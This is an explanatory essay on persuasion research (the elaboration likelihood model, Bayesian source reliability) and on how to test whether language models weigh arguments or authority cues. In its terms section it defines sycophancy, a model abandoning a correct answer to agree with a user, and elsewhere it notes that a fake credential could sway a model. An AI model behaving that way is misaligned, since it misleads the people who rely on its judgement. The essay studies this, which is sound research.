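# Do language models respond to argument quality or to peripheral cues of authority and confidence?

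## How did psychologists tell argument quality from peripheral cues in people?

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between the reasons a message gives and the features that accompany those reasons, such as the speaker's title or a confident tone. The same distinction applies when the recipient is a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to text with text. People ask these programs whether claims are true, and developers use one model to grade the answers of another. If a model judges a claim by the reasons given, anyone who wants to mislead it has to build a plausible argument for a false conclusion, but if it judges by title or tone, a made-up credential is enough, and the person who relies on its judgment may never notice. The method for testing which description fits language models better comes from experiments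 on American undergraduates around 1980.

### The elaboration likelihood model

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) sorted the previous 35 years of research into two groups. The first group of researchers studied how people understand arguments, remember them, produce their own and combine what they know into an overall judgement. The second studied association, in which attitudes shift because a position is paired with something pleasant or unpleasant, or with a credible, attractive or powerful source. Each group tended to play down the other's findings. Petty and Cacioppo thought that both processes clearly occurred and that the useful question was when each would dominate.

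Their answer was a psychological theory that became known as the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration is how much a recipient thinks about the content of a message. When people think about it a lot, persuasion takes the central route, in which they weigh the arguments and only strong ones persuade them. When they think about it little, persuasion takes the peripheral route, in which they rely on a simple cue and do little weighing of the arguments. A peripheral cue is any feature of the message other than its reasons. The cue psychologists have studied most is source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the speaker appears.

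Motivation and ability determine how much elaboration takes place. Judging an argument takes effort, and nobody can examine every advertisement, editorial and campaign leaflet, so people make that effort where a mistaken opinion would have consequences for them. But even a listener who cares a great deal about a proposal cannot tell a good argument from a bad one over a noisy radio or without any knowledge of the subject, and has to rely on simpler cues. Petty and colleagues expected anything that affects motivation or ability to change which route people take, including distraction, repetition of the message and the number of people who share responsibility for judging it.

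Attitudes that people had changed by thinking also seemed to last longer than attitudes that rested on a cue, and they tended to predict behaviour. The central route does not guarantee truth, though, because a person can think hard about an argument and still judge it badly.

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) recall that it grew out of the question of whether people change their attitudes only through careful scrutiny or sometimes with less effort. Systematic processing corresponds roughly to the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right. Chaiken emphasized more than Petty and Cacioppo did that the two can happen at once and affect each other.

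Chaiken (1980) also shows how hard it is to separate argument quality from peripheral cues. Participants received either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Those with a high stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Those with a low stake responded to likability and not to the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues pointed out that these results may not demonstrate two routes to persuasion, because a listener can notice that a speaker has many arguments without judging whether any of them is good. The number of arguments might therefore have been another peripheral cue. A better test had to hold the number of arguments fixed and vary their quality.

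### The 1981 experiment

Petty and colleagues recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. As a cover story, they told the students that the university was reviewing its policies, that the new chancellor had asked several people and groups for recommendations, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings of these for possible broadcast on campus radio. Each student then listened over headphones to a recorded argument that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, an idea most students could be expected to dislike. Afterwards, the experimenters asked for the student's own view, on the pretext that it might affect the ratings of broadcast quality.

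Three things varied, each independently of the others.

The first was the quality of the arguments. The strong version used statistics and other data, for example that declining scores on standardised tests had reversed at universities which introduced such exams. The weak version relied on quotation, opinion and anecdote, such as that a friend of the author had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both recordings contained eight arguments and were the same length, and people in a pretest found them equally easy to follow. The experimenters had picked the strong arguments because they drew mostly favourable thoughts from pretest readers, and the weak ones because they drew mostly counterarguments. This procedure defines strength by its effect on people, and Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, objected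 that it mixes how strong an argument is with how welcome its content is.

The second was the recording's stated source. Half of the students read that it drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor of education, and the other half read that it drew on a report by a local high school class. The voice on the tape was the same in every condition.

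The third was personal relevance. Half of the students learned that the changes would take effect the following year, so they might have to take the exam themselves. The rest learned that the changes were ten years away.

The experimenters combined two measures of attitude into a standardised score, where zero is the average of everyone in the analysis and one unit is a standard deviation. A separate group of 18 students, who heard no recording, scored −.18. The eight experimental groups scored as follows.

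| | High relevance, expert source | High relevance, inexpert source | Low relevance, expert source | Low relevance, inexpert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | .64 | .61 | .40 | −.12 |
| Weak arguments | −.38 | −.58 | .25 | −.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments produced attitudes more than a full standard deviation more favourable than weak ones did, whether the source was a national commission or a high-school class. Changing the source shifted attitudes by .03 standard deviations when the arguments were strong and by .20 when they were weak. Among students for whom the exam was ten years off, the source mattered more than the quality of the arguments. Strong arguments had an advantage of only about .3 over weak ones, averaged over the two sources, while the commission had an advantage of about .7 over the high-school class. When the commission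 was the source, weak arguments (.25) did nearly as well as strong ones (.40).

The evidence for two routes comes from that reversal, and neither overall effect could have provided it. Across all the students, Petty and colleagues found that strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones and that the expert source was more persuasive than the inexpert one, both by wide statistical margins. Those two results show that arguments and sources both matter, but not how. An effect of the source does not prove that listeners ignored the content, since an expert's endorsement can itself be evidence. Listeners could also have favored the strong arguments without weighing them, because the strong recording was full of statistics that might have impressed a student who never asked what they showed.

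The manipulation of relevance is what separates these readings. The recordings were identical for both groups; only the date of the proposed change differed. If students had merely responded to the sound of statistics, there is no obvious reason why the advantage of the strong recording should have more than tripled when the exam came closer. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

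(strong − weak, high relevance) − (strong − weak, low relevance) ≈ 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8

(expert − inexpert, high relevance) − (expert − inexpert, low relevance) ≈ 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6

When people are more motivated to think, argument quality has a larger effect and the source has a smaller one. A single process can't easily explain these opposite changes. If relevance had simply made students pay more attention to everything, both effects would have grown.

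A memory test at the end indicated that relevance had apparently changed how students evaluated the arguments rather than how many they took in. Students recalled somewhat more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but relevance had no effect on recall, and how much a student remembered was almost unrelated to how far that student agreed. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments under high relevance ended up significantly more favourable than the students who heard no recording.

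The experiment was small, however, with about 18 students in each cell. The interaction between relevance and argument quality was reasonably clear (p < .02), but the one between relevance and expertise only just reached p < .05. In the low-relevance half, the commission had a significant advantage over the high-school class only when the arguments were weak. The manipulations of expertise and argument quality also overlapped, since argument quality affected how qualified students thought the author was more than the stated source did. Their average ratings of the author's qualifications were 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, compared with 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the high-school class.

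Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same crossover with a magazine advertisement that made strong or weak claims and was endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The strength of the claims had more influence on readers who were highly involved with the product, while the type of endorser had more influence on those who were less involved.

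Other studies have produced less consistent results. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes the results of tests of this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable". *Does negative marriage discourse on social media deter marriage?*, a survey of users of the Chinese platform Weibo, found that personal relevance slightly strengthened the effects of both argument quality and source credibility, whereas the 1981 result would suggest that credibility should matter less. The survey measured everything at one time and manipulated nothing, so it is weak evidence against an experiment, but it is some reason to doubt that the crossover always occurs. Manipulating people's ability to think about a message has not always had the expected effect either. In *The danger of not being typical*, an experiment with a bank's web pages, some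 participants did a working-memory task that should have left them less capacity to think about the message. Strong messages kept their advantage over weak ones, and the task did not significantly change the size of that advantage.

### When a cue changes how people read the arguments

The 1981 experiment used arguments that were clearly good or clearly bad. Many real arguments are neither, which makes it harder to separate the effects of arguments from those of cues. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) varied the importance of the task and the credibility of the source, and used clearly strong, clearly weak and ambiguous messages. When the task was unimportant, only credibility affected attitudes. When the task was important and the arguments were unambiguous, the content could override the source's credibility. Both results agree with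 Petty and Cacioppo.

The new finding was that a source's credibility influenced even people who had reason to think hard, if the message was ambiguous. This was partly because they interpreted the arguments more favourably when the source was credible. *The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic* (1994) describes a related result. The experimenters put students into a happy or a sad mood and showed them a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source had more influence on the attitudes of the sad students, and it also biased their thoughts about the message.

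A source effect is hard to interpret because it can arise in more than one way. Suppose that a recipient rates a claim higher when a professor makes it. The recipient may have skipped the arguments, in which case better arguments would have made little difference. Or the recipient may have read every line and, wherever the text was ambiguous, chosen the meaning that a professor would more probably have intended. Better arguments might then have removed the influence of the source by leaving nothing to interpret. An experiment that uses only one kind of argument cannot distinguish these cases. Credentials can also lower a rating, because recipients may expect more from a professor and be disappointed by arguments they would accept from a student.

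Prior belief has a similar influence on what looks like careful evaluation. A 2024 study by Deans-Browne and colleagues, listed in FORRT's replication register as *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, confirmed that people prefer arguments that agree with what they already think. The same participants rated arguments from authority below inconsistent arguments. So people who are explicitly asked to grade arguments may mark down an appeal to authority. This is slightly at odds with the Missouri students, who were swayed by the name of a commission when little was at stake, but grading an argument is a different task from being persuaded by a message.

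### The replication dispute

Besides varying relevance, psychologists studied motivation by comparing people who differ in how much they like thinking. Cacioppo and Petty called this trait need for cognition and wrote a questionnaire to measure it, keeping the items that separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. If the theory is right, argument quality should make more difference to people who score high. In a 1983 study, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris had a little over a hundred people from the top and bottom thirds of the scale read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, and the gap was wider among those with a high need for cognition. Both effects were large. Argument strength accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in ratings that other factors left unexplained, and its interaction with need for cognition accounted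 for 17 per cent.

Many Labs 3, a collaboration that repeated ten psychological findings at some twenty sites, did not detect the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength (p = .72). Its 2,365 laboratory participants rated strong arguments above weak ones, although the effect had shrunk from 59 per cent to about 3 per cent. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the outcome as "mixed". That label fits the two results but overstates the support for the theory, because only the interaction tested it.

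Many Labs 3 may have missed the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength because it measured need for cognition with six items where the original scale had 34. The short version was less reliable, which tends to hide real relationships, but the organisers doubted that this alone could have erased the effect in so large a sample. Perhaps the arguments differed too little in strength for need for cognition to make a visible difference. But in that case the interaction should have been larger at the sites where the arguments differed more in their effect, and the trend across sites, though not significant, was in the opposite direction.

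Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication failed because of its methods, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of their objections by running a revised procedure alongside the one from Many Labs 3. The interaction appeared only with the revised procedure, which suggested that the problem lay in the replication rather than the original finding.

Members of the Many Labs group repeated the comparison at nine locations with 1,219 participants (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). With the revised procedure, they found the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality (p < .001). They did not find that this procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 version (p = .135), which had been the reply's main claim. Both effect sizes that Luttrell, Petty and Xu had reported fell outside the new confidence intervals. Ebersole and colleagues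 still recommended the revised procedure, with large samples, for further work on the question.

The surviving interaction was small, at 0.025 on the scale that Ebersole and colleagues used (Cohen's f²), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.056. The 1983 result converts to about 0.20 on the same scale, eight times as large. Part of that gap comes from study design, because comparing only the top and bottom thirds of a scale exaggerates differences. Even so, a study needs a little over 300 participants for a four-in-five chance of detecting an interaction of 0.025. The classic experiments had between 100 and 150, and studies that small usually overestimate a small effect when they do detect it.

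Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argued instead that a failed replication is open to as many interpretations as a successful original study, especially when its measures may not have captured the same thing in a new population. They concluded that replicators should also have to rule out alternative explanations. This principle is sound, and it applies equally to replies that blame the procedure for a failed replication. The nine-site study tested that explanation directly and found little support for it.

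None of these studies repeated the 1981 experiment, which manipulated relevance instead of using a personality scale, and none varied the source of the message. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health*, a review of research on health claims, pooled 16 estimates and found a small average advantage for expert sources (0.20 of a standard deviation), with very large variation between studies. The direction of the need-for-cognition result has held up better than its size. Experiments that apply the 1981 design to language models may find much smaller interactions than those in the table above, and would need enough trials to detect them.

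### Terms for language models

A language model's prompt is the text it receives: the user's question, any accompanying documents, and instructions from whoever built the application. Arguments and cues both reach the model as words in the prompt. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers shape the model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters or other models rate more highly. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It resembles elaboration, but the answer may not depend on it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate, such as when it abandons a correct answer because the user says it is wrong.

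## When is it reasonable to be moved by who is speaking?

The Missouri students who sided with a national commission when little was at stake were taking a shortcut, but not necessarily making a mistake, because a commission on higher education probably knows more about university exams than a high-school class does. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of medical advice, which should be treated differently when it comes from a doctor than when it comes from an anonymous blog. The persuasion experiments show what moves people, but judging whether it should move them requires a standard for how much a speaker's identity is worth as evidence, which probability theory supplies.

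### A worked example

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that a recipient is 95% sure of A. An expert who is right 90% of the time on such questions says the answer is B. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. Being 95% sure of A means odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The expert says "B" 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when A is true, so hearing "B" is nine times as likely if B is true. That factor of nine is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and the recipient multiplies the old odds by it to get the new ones:

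odds of A to B = (19 : 1) × (1 : 9) = 19 : 9

The probability of A is now 19/28, or about 68%. The recipient should be much less confident than before but still answer A. The result is different for a novice who is right 60% of the time, or for a recipient who starts out undecided.

| Confidence in A beforehand | After an expert says B | After a novice says B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 93% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

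The recipient should change answers only when the speaker's accuracy is higher than the recipient's own confidence. The same rule holds for a question with four options if the speaker's errors and the recipient's doubts are spread evenly over the alternatives. An undecided recipient has no other reason to favour either answer, so even the novice's weak evidence should move that recipient towards B.

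The calculation assumes that the recipient's confidence is justified. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time in such cases should start from odds of 7 to 3 and lower their confidence in A to about 21% after hearing the expert. The expert's 90% accuracy also has to apply to the question at hand, because a good record on easy questions is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. A recipient who stays 95% sure of A after hearing the expert has also made a mistake, but one that can't be detected from the final answer alone.

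### Argument and source in one calculation

The expert in this example gave no reasons. To deal with speakers who do, Hahn and colleagues used a simple model of the kind that the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann had explored in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It has three yes-or-no variables: whether a hypothesis H is true, whether the source is reliable (Rel), and whether the source reports a particular piece of evidence (Rep). The probability of hearing the report if H is true is

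P(Rep | H) = P(Rep | H, Rel) × P(Rel) + P(Rep | H, not Rel) × P(not Rel)

The first term covers the case where the source is reliable and the second the case where it isn't, each weighted by its case's probability. The same sum, calculated assuming H is false, gives the probability of hearing the report in that case. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a single likelihood ratio that combines the strength of the evidence with the reliability of the source.

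A doubtful source limits how far any evidence can reasonably move a recipient. Suppose a recipient starts out 50% confident in a claim, thinks the source is 60% likely to be reliable, and assumes that an unreliable source would make the report half the time whether or not the claim is true. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 would raise the recipient's confidence to 99% if it came from a fully reliable source, but only to about 79% if it came from this one. Even conclusive evidence from this source could not raise it above 80%, because the source might have made the report regardless of the truth.

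The quality of an argument is also evidence about its source. A stranger who argues carefully and in detail is more likely to be an expert, and Bovens and Hartmann worked out how to make such inferences. The Missouri students who thought better of the author after hearing strong arguments were therefore being sensible, although this complicated the experiment. Weak arguments can similarly count against a claim. If a reference letter for a university applicant mentions only that he is punctual and polite, a reader who thinks the writer knows what such letters should contain will treat the omission of his ability as evidence against him.

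Reliability depends on both expertise and trustworthiness, since a speaker may know the answer and still have a motive to hide it. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a Bayesian model that represents the two separately, and found that people's ratings of appeals to experts broadly agreed with it. When the speaker is a well-informed liar, the recipient should become more confident that the claim is false.

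Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people combine source and argument in roughly this way. In the first, 97 school students in Wales read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. One dialogue, for example, was about a drug that had shown no side effects in either one experiment or fifty, according to either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, which were especially high when fifty experiments were combined with a good source. In the second, 120 undergraduates read a strong, weak or very weak case for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email, and rated their own belief before and after. The source made a reliable difference only to the weak case, not to the strong or very weak one.

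The Bayesian account can explain both patterns. A source may matter more as evidence gets stronger, or less if the evidence alone is strong enough to bring belief near its maximum. Without numerical predictions, few results would have contradicted the account, so the two experiments test it only weakly.

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen made numerical predictions for workplace email. They analysed answers from 232 full-time employees, who read exchanges in which one colleague advised another and estimated, before and after reading, how likely the recipient was to take the advice. On a scale of 0 to 100, a reliable sender added about 21 points to the change in this estimate, and a strong argument added about 19. A note that ChatGPT had edited the email subtracted about 7 points but did not detectably change the effect of the sender or the argument. Predictions from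 a Bayesian model accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in people's final estimates. The fit is impressive, but the researchers had used a pilot study to select senders and arguments that people rated as clearly good or clearly bad. With such sharp contrasts, many models in which both factors help would have fitted well.

### One route or two?

If source and argument feed into one calculation, persuasion may not need two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that it doesn't. Their theory, the unimodel, treats cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence. Both support a conclusion when combined with an if-then rule that the recipient already accepts. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore prohibit it. A listener who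 believes in prohibiting whatever thins the ozone layer can reach the conclusion from what Smith says about freon. Another listener, who believes that experts' opinions are valid, can reach it from the fact that Smith is an expert.

The obvious objection is the 1981 crossover result, in which students with a personal stake were influenced more by the arguments and less by the source. Kruglanski and Thompson replied that the source description was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came later, so students with little at stake may have used whatever was easiest to take in. In thirteen prominent studies from the two-route tradition, the two researchers judged the cue easier to process than the arguments every time, and the cue never came after the arguments.

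They therefore made the cue long. Students at the University of Maryland read a full-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, who specialised either in university curricula or in physical education for young children. They then all read the same letter from him in favour of comprehensive exams. On a scale from −4 to 4, students who thought their own university might adopt the exams scored .22 if Whittaker was an expert and −.95 if he was not. For students who thought the exams would affect only universities in the Midwest, his expertise made no reliable difference. This reverses the 1981 pattern. In a second experiment all the students had a personal stake, and the expert was again more persuasive (.71 against −.74), but his advantage disappeared among students who had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. Absorbing a long cue apparently takes motivation and attention, just as absorbing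 an argument does.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory already had an answer to this, because it allowed a source to persuade by either the peripheral or the central route. People who think little about a message can use its source as a simple cue, while people who think hard can examine the source as an argument. For example, an attractive person advertising a beauty product gives a careful viewer some evidence that the product works. People who think a moderate amount may use the source to decide whether the message is worth their attention. On this reading, the Maryland students with a personal stake took the central route and studied the résumé as evidence.

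The article drew fifteen commentaries, including one from Petty and colleagues. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) responded in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. A later defence of the two routes, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, concludes that the unimodel explains nothing the older theory cannot, and that a qualitative distinction between processes helps to predict when and how attitudes change. According to *Persuasion*, a brief history of the field, researchers had adopted theories with several processes because earlier work, which assumed that each variable could act in only one way, had produced many inconsistent findings.

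The answer saves the theory, but it means that an effect of the source is no longer enough by itself to show that people took the peripheral route. Both sides agree that a source can be evidence and that effort changes how people use it, but they disagree about whether thinking less is a different process or less of the same one. The résumé experiments do not settle that disagreement, but they do show that earlier studies confused whether information was a cue with how easy it was to process.

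Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tried to test the two models against each other. They had 260 people read about a woman who was choosing a purchase or a bet and got advice from a man. Half of the participants read about women with experience and a lot at stake, and half about women with neither. Source and argument both mattered in both halves, and taking the woman's experience and stakes into account raised the share of variation explained only from 55 to 56 per cent. Madsen and Wong counted this in favour of the Bayesian model. But the participants were predicting how a fictional character would react, and the experiment did not vary how hard they themselves thought, which is what the elaboration likelihood model is about. The results were also a problem for the Bayesian model, because source and argument interacted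 only when the character had reason to think hard.

### When the source should stop mattering

A speaker's identity is useful as a substitute for something the recipient hasn't checked. It follows that once a recipient has fully checked an argument, the identity of the speaker should add nothing. Philosophers say that the argument then screens off the source:

P(H | argument fully checked, source) = P(H | argument fully checked)

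If someone claims that 391 is not prime because it equals 17 × 23, anyone can check the claim by doing the multiplication. After that, they no longer need to know whether the speaker was a professor of mathematics or a child.

Few arguments meet this condition so easily. The recipient has to check the premises as well as the steps. A reader of the drug dialogue can see that fifty clean experiments would be good evidence of safety, but has only the source's word that anyone ran them. The argument also has to include everything relevant that the speaker knows. An expert who gives one poor reason for B may have better ones they didn't mention, so their opinion can still be evidence for B after that reason is refuted.

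Most checking is partial, so the source still provides some evidence of whether an argument is sound. In a hypothetical case, 40% of novices' derivations and 5% of experts' contain a flaw, and a recipient's check catches 90% of flawed derivations and never rejects a sound one. Of the derivations that pass, about 6% of the novices' and 0.5% of the experts' are still flawed. It is still reasonable to trust the expert's a little more, but the gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to less than 6, and a more thorough check would shrink it further.

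A reasonable recipient should therefore rely less on the source as the argument becomes easier to check. People show signs of this. Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers relied on the source when the message was ambiguous, and the watchdog helped the energy drink most when the case for it was middling. A recipient that can verify every step and premise but still changes its answer when the speaker's title changes has made an error.

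### Which cues carry evidence

The likelihood ratio can also be used to sort cues. A track record on similar questions is direct evidence because it estimates the accuracy used in the calculation, and researchers have measured how far such records move language models. Whether several reports are independent matters just as much. If two experts who are each right 90% of the time arrive at B independently, the odds for the recipient who was 95% sure of A fall from 19:1 to 19:81. That leaves A at 19%, so the recipient should switch to B. If the second expert only repeated the first, A should stay at 68%, even after ten more people repeat it.

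A speaker's title and stated confidence are evidence only under some conditions. A title helps if the people who hold it are more often right about the question, and if the speaker really holds it. Anyone can type "I am a professor" into a chat window. Suppose half of the people who do so are professors who are right 90% of the time, and the other half guess between two answers, A and B. Together they are right 70% of the time. If one of them says the answer is B, a model that was 95% confident in A should lower its confidence to 89%. If the speaker were verified as one of the professors, the model should lower it to 68%.

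Confident wording is informative when a speaker's confidence rises and falls with their accuracy. If a colleague is right 95% of the time when they say they are "certain" and 60% of the time when they say they are "fairly sure", it is reasonable to give more weight to the claims they are certain about. The word "certain" adds nothing from someone who uses it about everything, and a person who wants to mislead has good reason to use it.

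The order in which two answers appear is normally no evidence of which is correct. When an experimenter shuffles them, the true answer is equally likely to be in either place, so the likelihood ratio is one. A person or model that tends to prefer whichever answer comes first is therefore making an error, however good the reasons it gives. Order can be informative within a single text, because a writer may put the best reason first.

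## How can one test which route a language model follows?

The Missouri experiment could tell two routes apart because it crossed argument quality, source expertise and the students' motivation to think. The same design can work for a language model, but two of these factors need new definitions. Because a model has no final exam to take, the experimenter has to vary how much it thinks by some means other than personal relevance. The experimenter also needs a criterion for argument strength that doesn't depend on whether readers found the argument persuasive.

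### Three factors and two effects

The experimenter first asks the model a set of questions with two possible answers each, without any message, and records its answers and confidence. For each question, they write one message with a strong argument and one with a weak argument for the same answer. They attribute each message once to an expert and once to a novice, changing only the line that names the speaker. They then run all four messages twice, once with little opportunity for the model to think before answering and once with a lot. They measure the adoption rate, which is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer that the message argued for.

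Two differences summarise the four adoption rates at each level of thinking. If ES is the rate after a strong argument from an expert, NW the rate after a weak argument from a novice, and so on, the argument effect S and the source effect A are

S = ½ × [(ES − EW) + (NS − NW)]

A = ½ × [(ES − NS) + (EW − NW)]

S is the gain in percentage points from replacing a weak argument with a strong one, averaged over the two speakers. A is the gain from replacing the novice with the expert, averaged over the two arguments. The rates in the following table are hypothetical.

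| Hypothetical adoption rates (%) | Expert, strong | Expert, weak | Novice, strong | Novice, weak | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little thinking | 70 | 62 | 45 | 37 | 8 | 25 |
| Much thinking | 80 | 35 | 74 | 29 | 45 | 6 |

With little thinking, this imaginary model adopts the expert's weak argument more often than the novice's strong one, but with much thinking it adopts the novice's strong argument more often. S rises by 37 points and A falls by 19, the same crossover that appeared among the students.

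Percentages can distort such a comparison because rates near 0 or 100 have little room to move. For example, an argument that adds 1 to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], raises an adoption rate of 50% to 73% but a rate of 95% only to 98%. A change in S measured in percentage points could therefore come from a change in the starting rate alone. The hypothetical crossover also appears in log-odds, where S rises from 0.34 to 1.97 and A falls from 1.03 to 0.31.

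The test also needs many trials, because a change in S is a difference between differences. With rates near 50% and independent trials, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in S requires about 1,570 trials in each of the eight conditions, or about 12,500 altogether. Trials on models are cheap enough to make this feasible, but they need to cover many different questions, because a result from repeating one question might hold only for that question.

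### Results that would count against two routes

If S and A both rise with more thinking, the simplest explanation is that the model attends more to everything in the prompt, which takes only one process. If both fall, the model has probably used the extra thinking to work out the answer itself, so the message matters less whatever it contains. If A is large and S is near zero at both levels of thinking, the model follows the source, but there is no evidence that it has a second route.

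The influence of different cues may also change in different directions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store, making 21,600 choices in total. A high reasoning setting reduced the influence of preselected products but increased the influence of social cues. Averaging over the two kinds of cue would have hidden both changes, so an experimenter should report A for each cue separately.

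Even a clean crossover would not prove that there are two processes. If the model combined argument and source in a single calculation, S would still rise and A would still fall, provided that thinking helps the model check the argument, because the source adds less information once the argument has been checked. To distinguish the two accounts, the experimenter could vary how hard the cue is to process. One version of the message might be attributed to "a professor of chemistry", and another might include a page-long CV that supports the same credentials. Kruglanski and Thompson's single-route theory predicts that thinking will increase the influence of the CV, as motivation did for the long résumé in their own experiment. Defenders of two routes can reply that the CV then counts as an argument. The model's answers alone may never settle that dispute, but they can show whether it weighs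 arguments when it has the chance to, which matters more to someone who relies on its judgement.

Adding ambiguous arguments as a third level of strength would also help. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a credible source changed how careful readers interpreted ambiguous arguments. If a model does the same, then even when it thinks at length, A should stay large for ambiguous messages but shrink for clearly strong or clearly weak ones.

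### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and colleagues chose their strong and weak arguments by how pretest readers responded to them. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, criticised this practice in the 1990s because it makes part of the result circular. If "strong" means "produces favourable thoughts in people who read carefully", we should expect strong arguments to persuade those people, and the finding is little evidence that they can recognise a good reason. A later review by Areni, *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, describes argument quality in this research as mostly a convenient tool, which researchers defined by pretests or by their own ad hoc interpretations.

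Areni and Lutz distinguished an argument's valence, which is how desirable the promised consequences are, from its strength, which is how well the argument shows that they will follow. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) recounts that when Areni and Lutz examined the classic arguments, the strong and weak versions differed in valence but not in strength. Judging strength means judging probability and logical coherence, which is harder than noticing that a consequence would be pleasant, so the 1981 students may have shown only that they could judge valence. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied the two properties separately, along with involvement, and found that texts were more persuasive when their arguments had strong valence.

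Factual questions avoid much of this problem, since a model has no stake in which answer is right. They still need a definition of argument strength that doesn't refer to persuasion. In mathematics, the experimenter can define strength as validity, then take a valid proof and break a single step while keeping the length, notation and tone the same. But a false conclusion has no valid proof, so the strong arguments can only support true answers. If the weak ones all supported false answers, a model that ignored every message and solved the problems itself would have a large S. The experimenter therefore has to compare valid and broken proofs of the same true statement. This shows how a model accepts good advice, but leaves its resistance to bad advice untested.

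One can study both with balanced questions, on which either answer can have a strong or a weak argument. Suppose a town can afford to repair only one of two bridges this year. The strong message for the north bridge is that 14 of its 60 steel cables have corroded, and the weak one is that 14 of its 60 lamp posts need repainting. Both use the same numbers and sound equally precise, but only the first is relevant to safety. In half of the trials, the same evidence concerns the south bridge instead. Neither answer is correct before the evidence is given, so prior knowledge of the answer can't produce a large S.

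An argument's structure can also determine its strength. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) includes some pairs of arguments in which one is stronger by construction because its conclusion is more specific. For example, if robins have some property, it is safer to conclude that all birds have it than that all animals do.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) matched strong and weak evidence very closely. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source, an analyst, estimated this share at 75% from 2,400 accounts. In the valid version, the analyst's 95% confidence interval ran from 72 to 78%. In the invalid version, it ran from 74.97 to 75.03%, which would require a sample of millions, and came with an extreme p-value. Both versions described the analysis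 in the same way.

Pradhan and Goley also asked the models to review each claim on its own. All six models spotted the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews, but none spotted an impossible p-value in a marketing example in more than 23%. This check is essential because a model that can't detect a flaw in an argument will give the argument full weight, however carefully it evaluates it. The models also criticised every valid claim, so the scoring has to be strict. Pradhan and Goley gave credit only for naming the actual flaw.

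### What could stand in for thinking?

The most direct substitute for elaboration is the reasoning budget, which is how much text a model may write before it answers, and which many current models let users set. It is closer to the ability to think than to the motivation, since a larger budget lets a model think for longer but gives it no added incentive to do so. Halimeh and colleagues compared a setting without reasoning with a high one, and checked that the high setting improved performance on a standard test of deliberate thinking. This check shows that the setting has an effect, but not that the model uses the additional text to consider the message. It may instead solve the question from scratch, or justify an answer it was going to give anyway. A model also still does some processing with reasoning off, because it performs a long computation for every word it produces. The comparison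 should at least use the same model with the setting on and off. Pradhan and Goley left one model family out of their comparison because its thinking and non-thinking versions were separately trained models.

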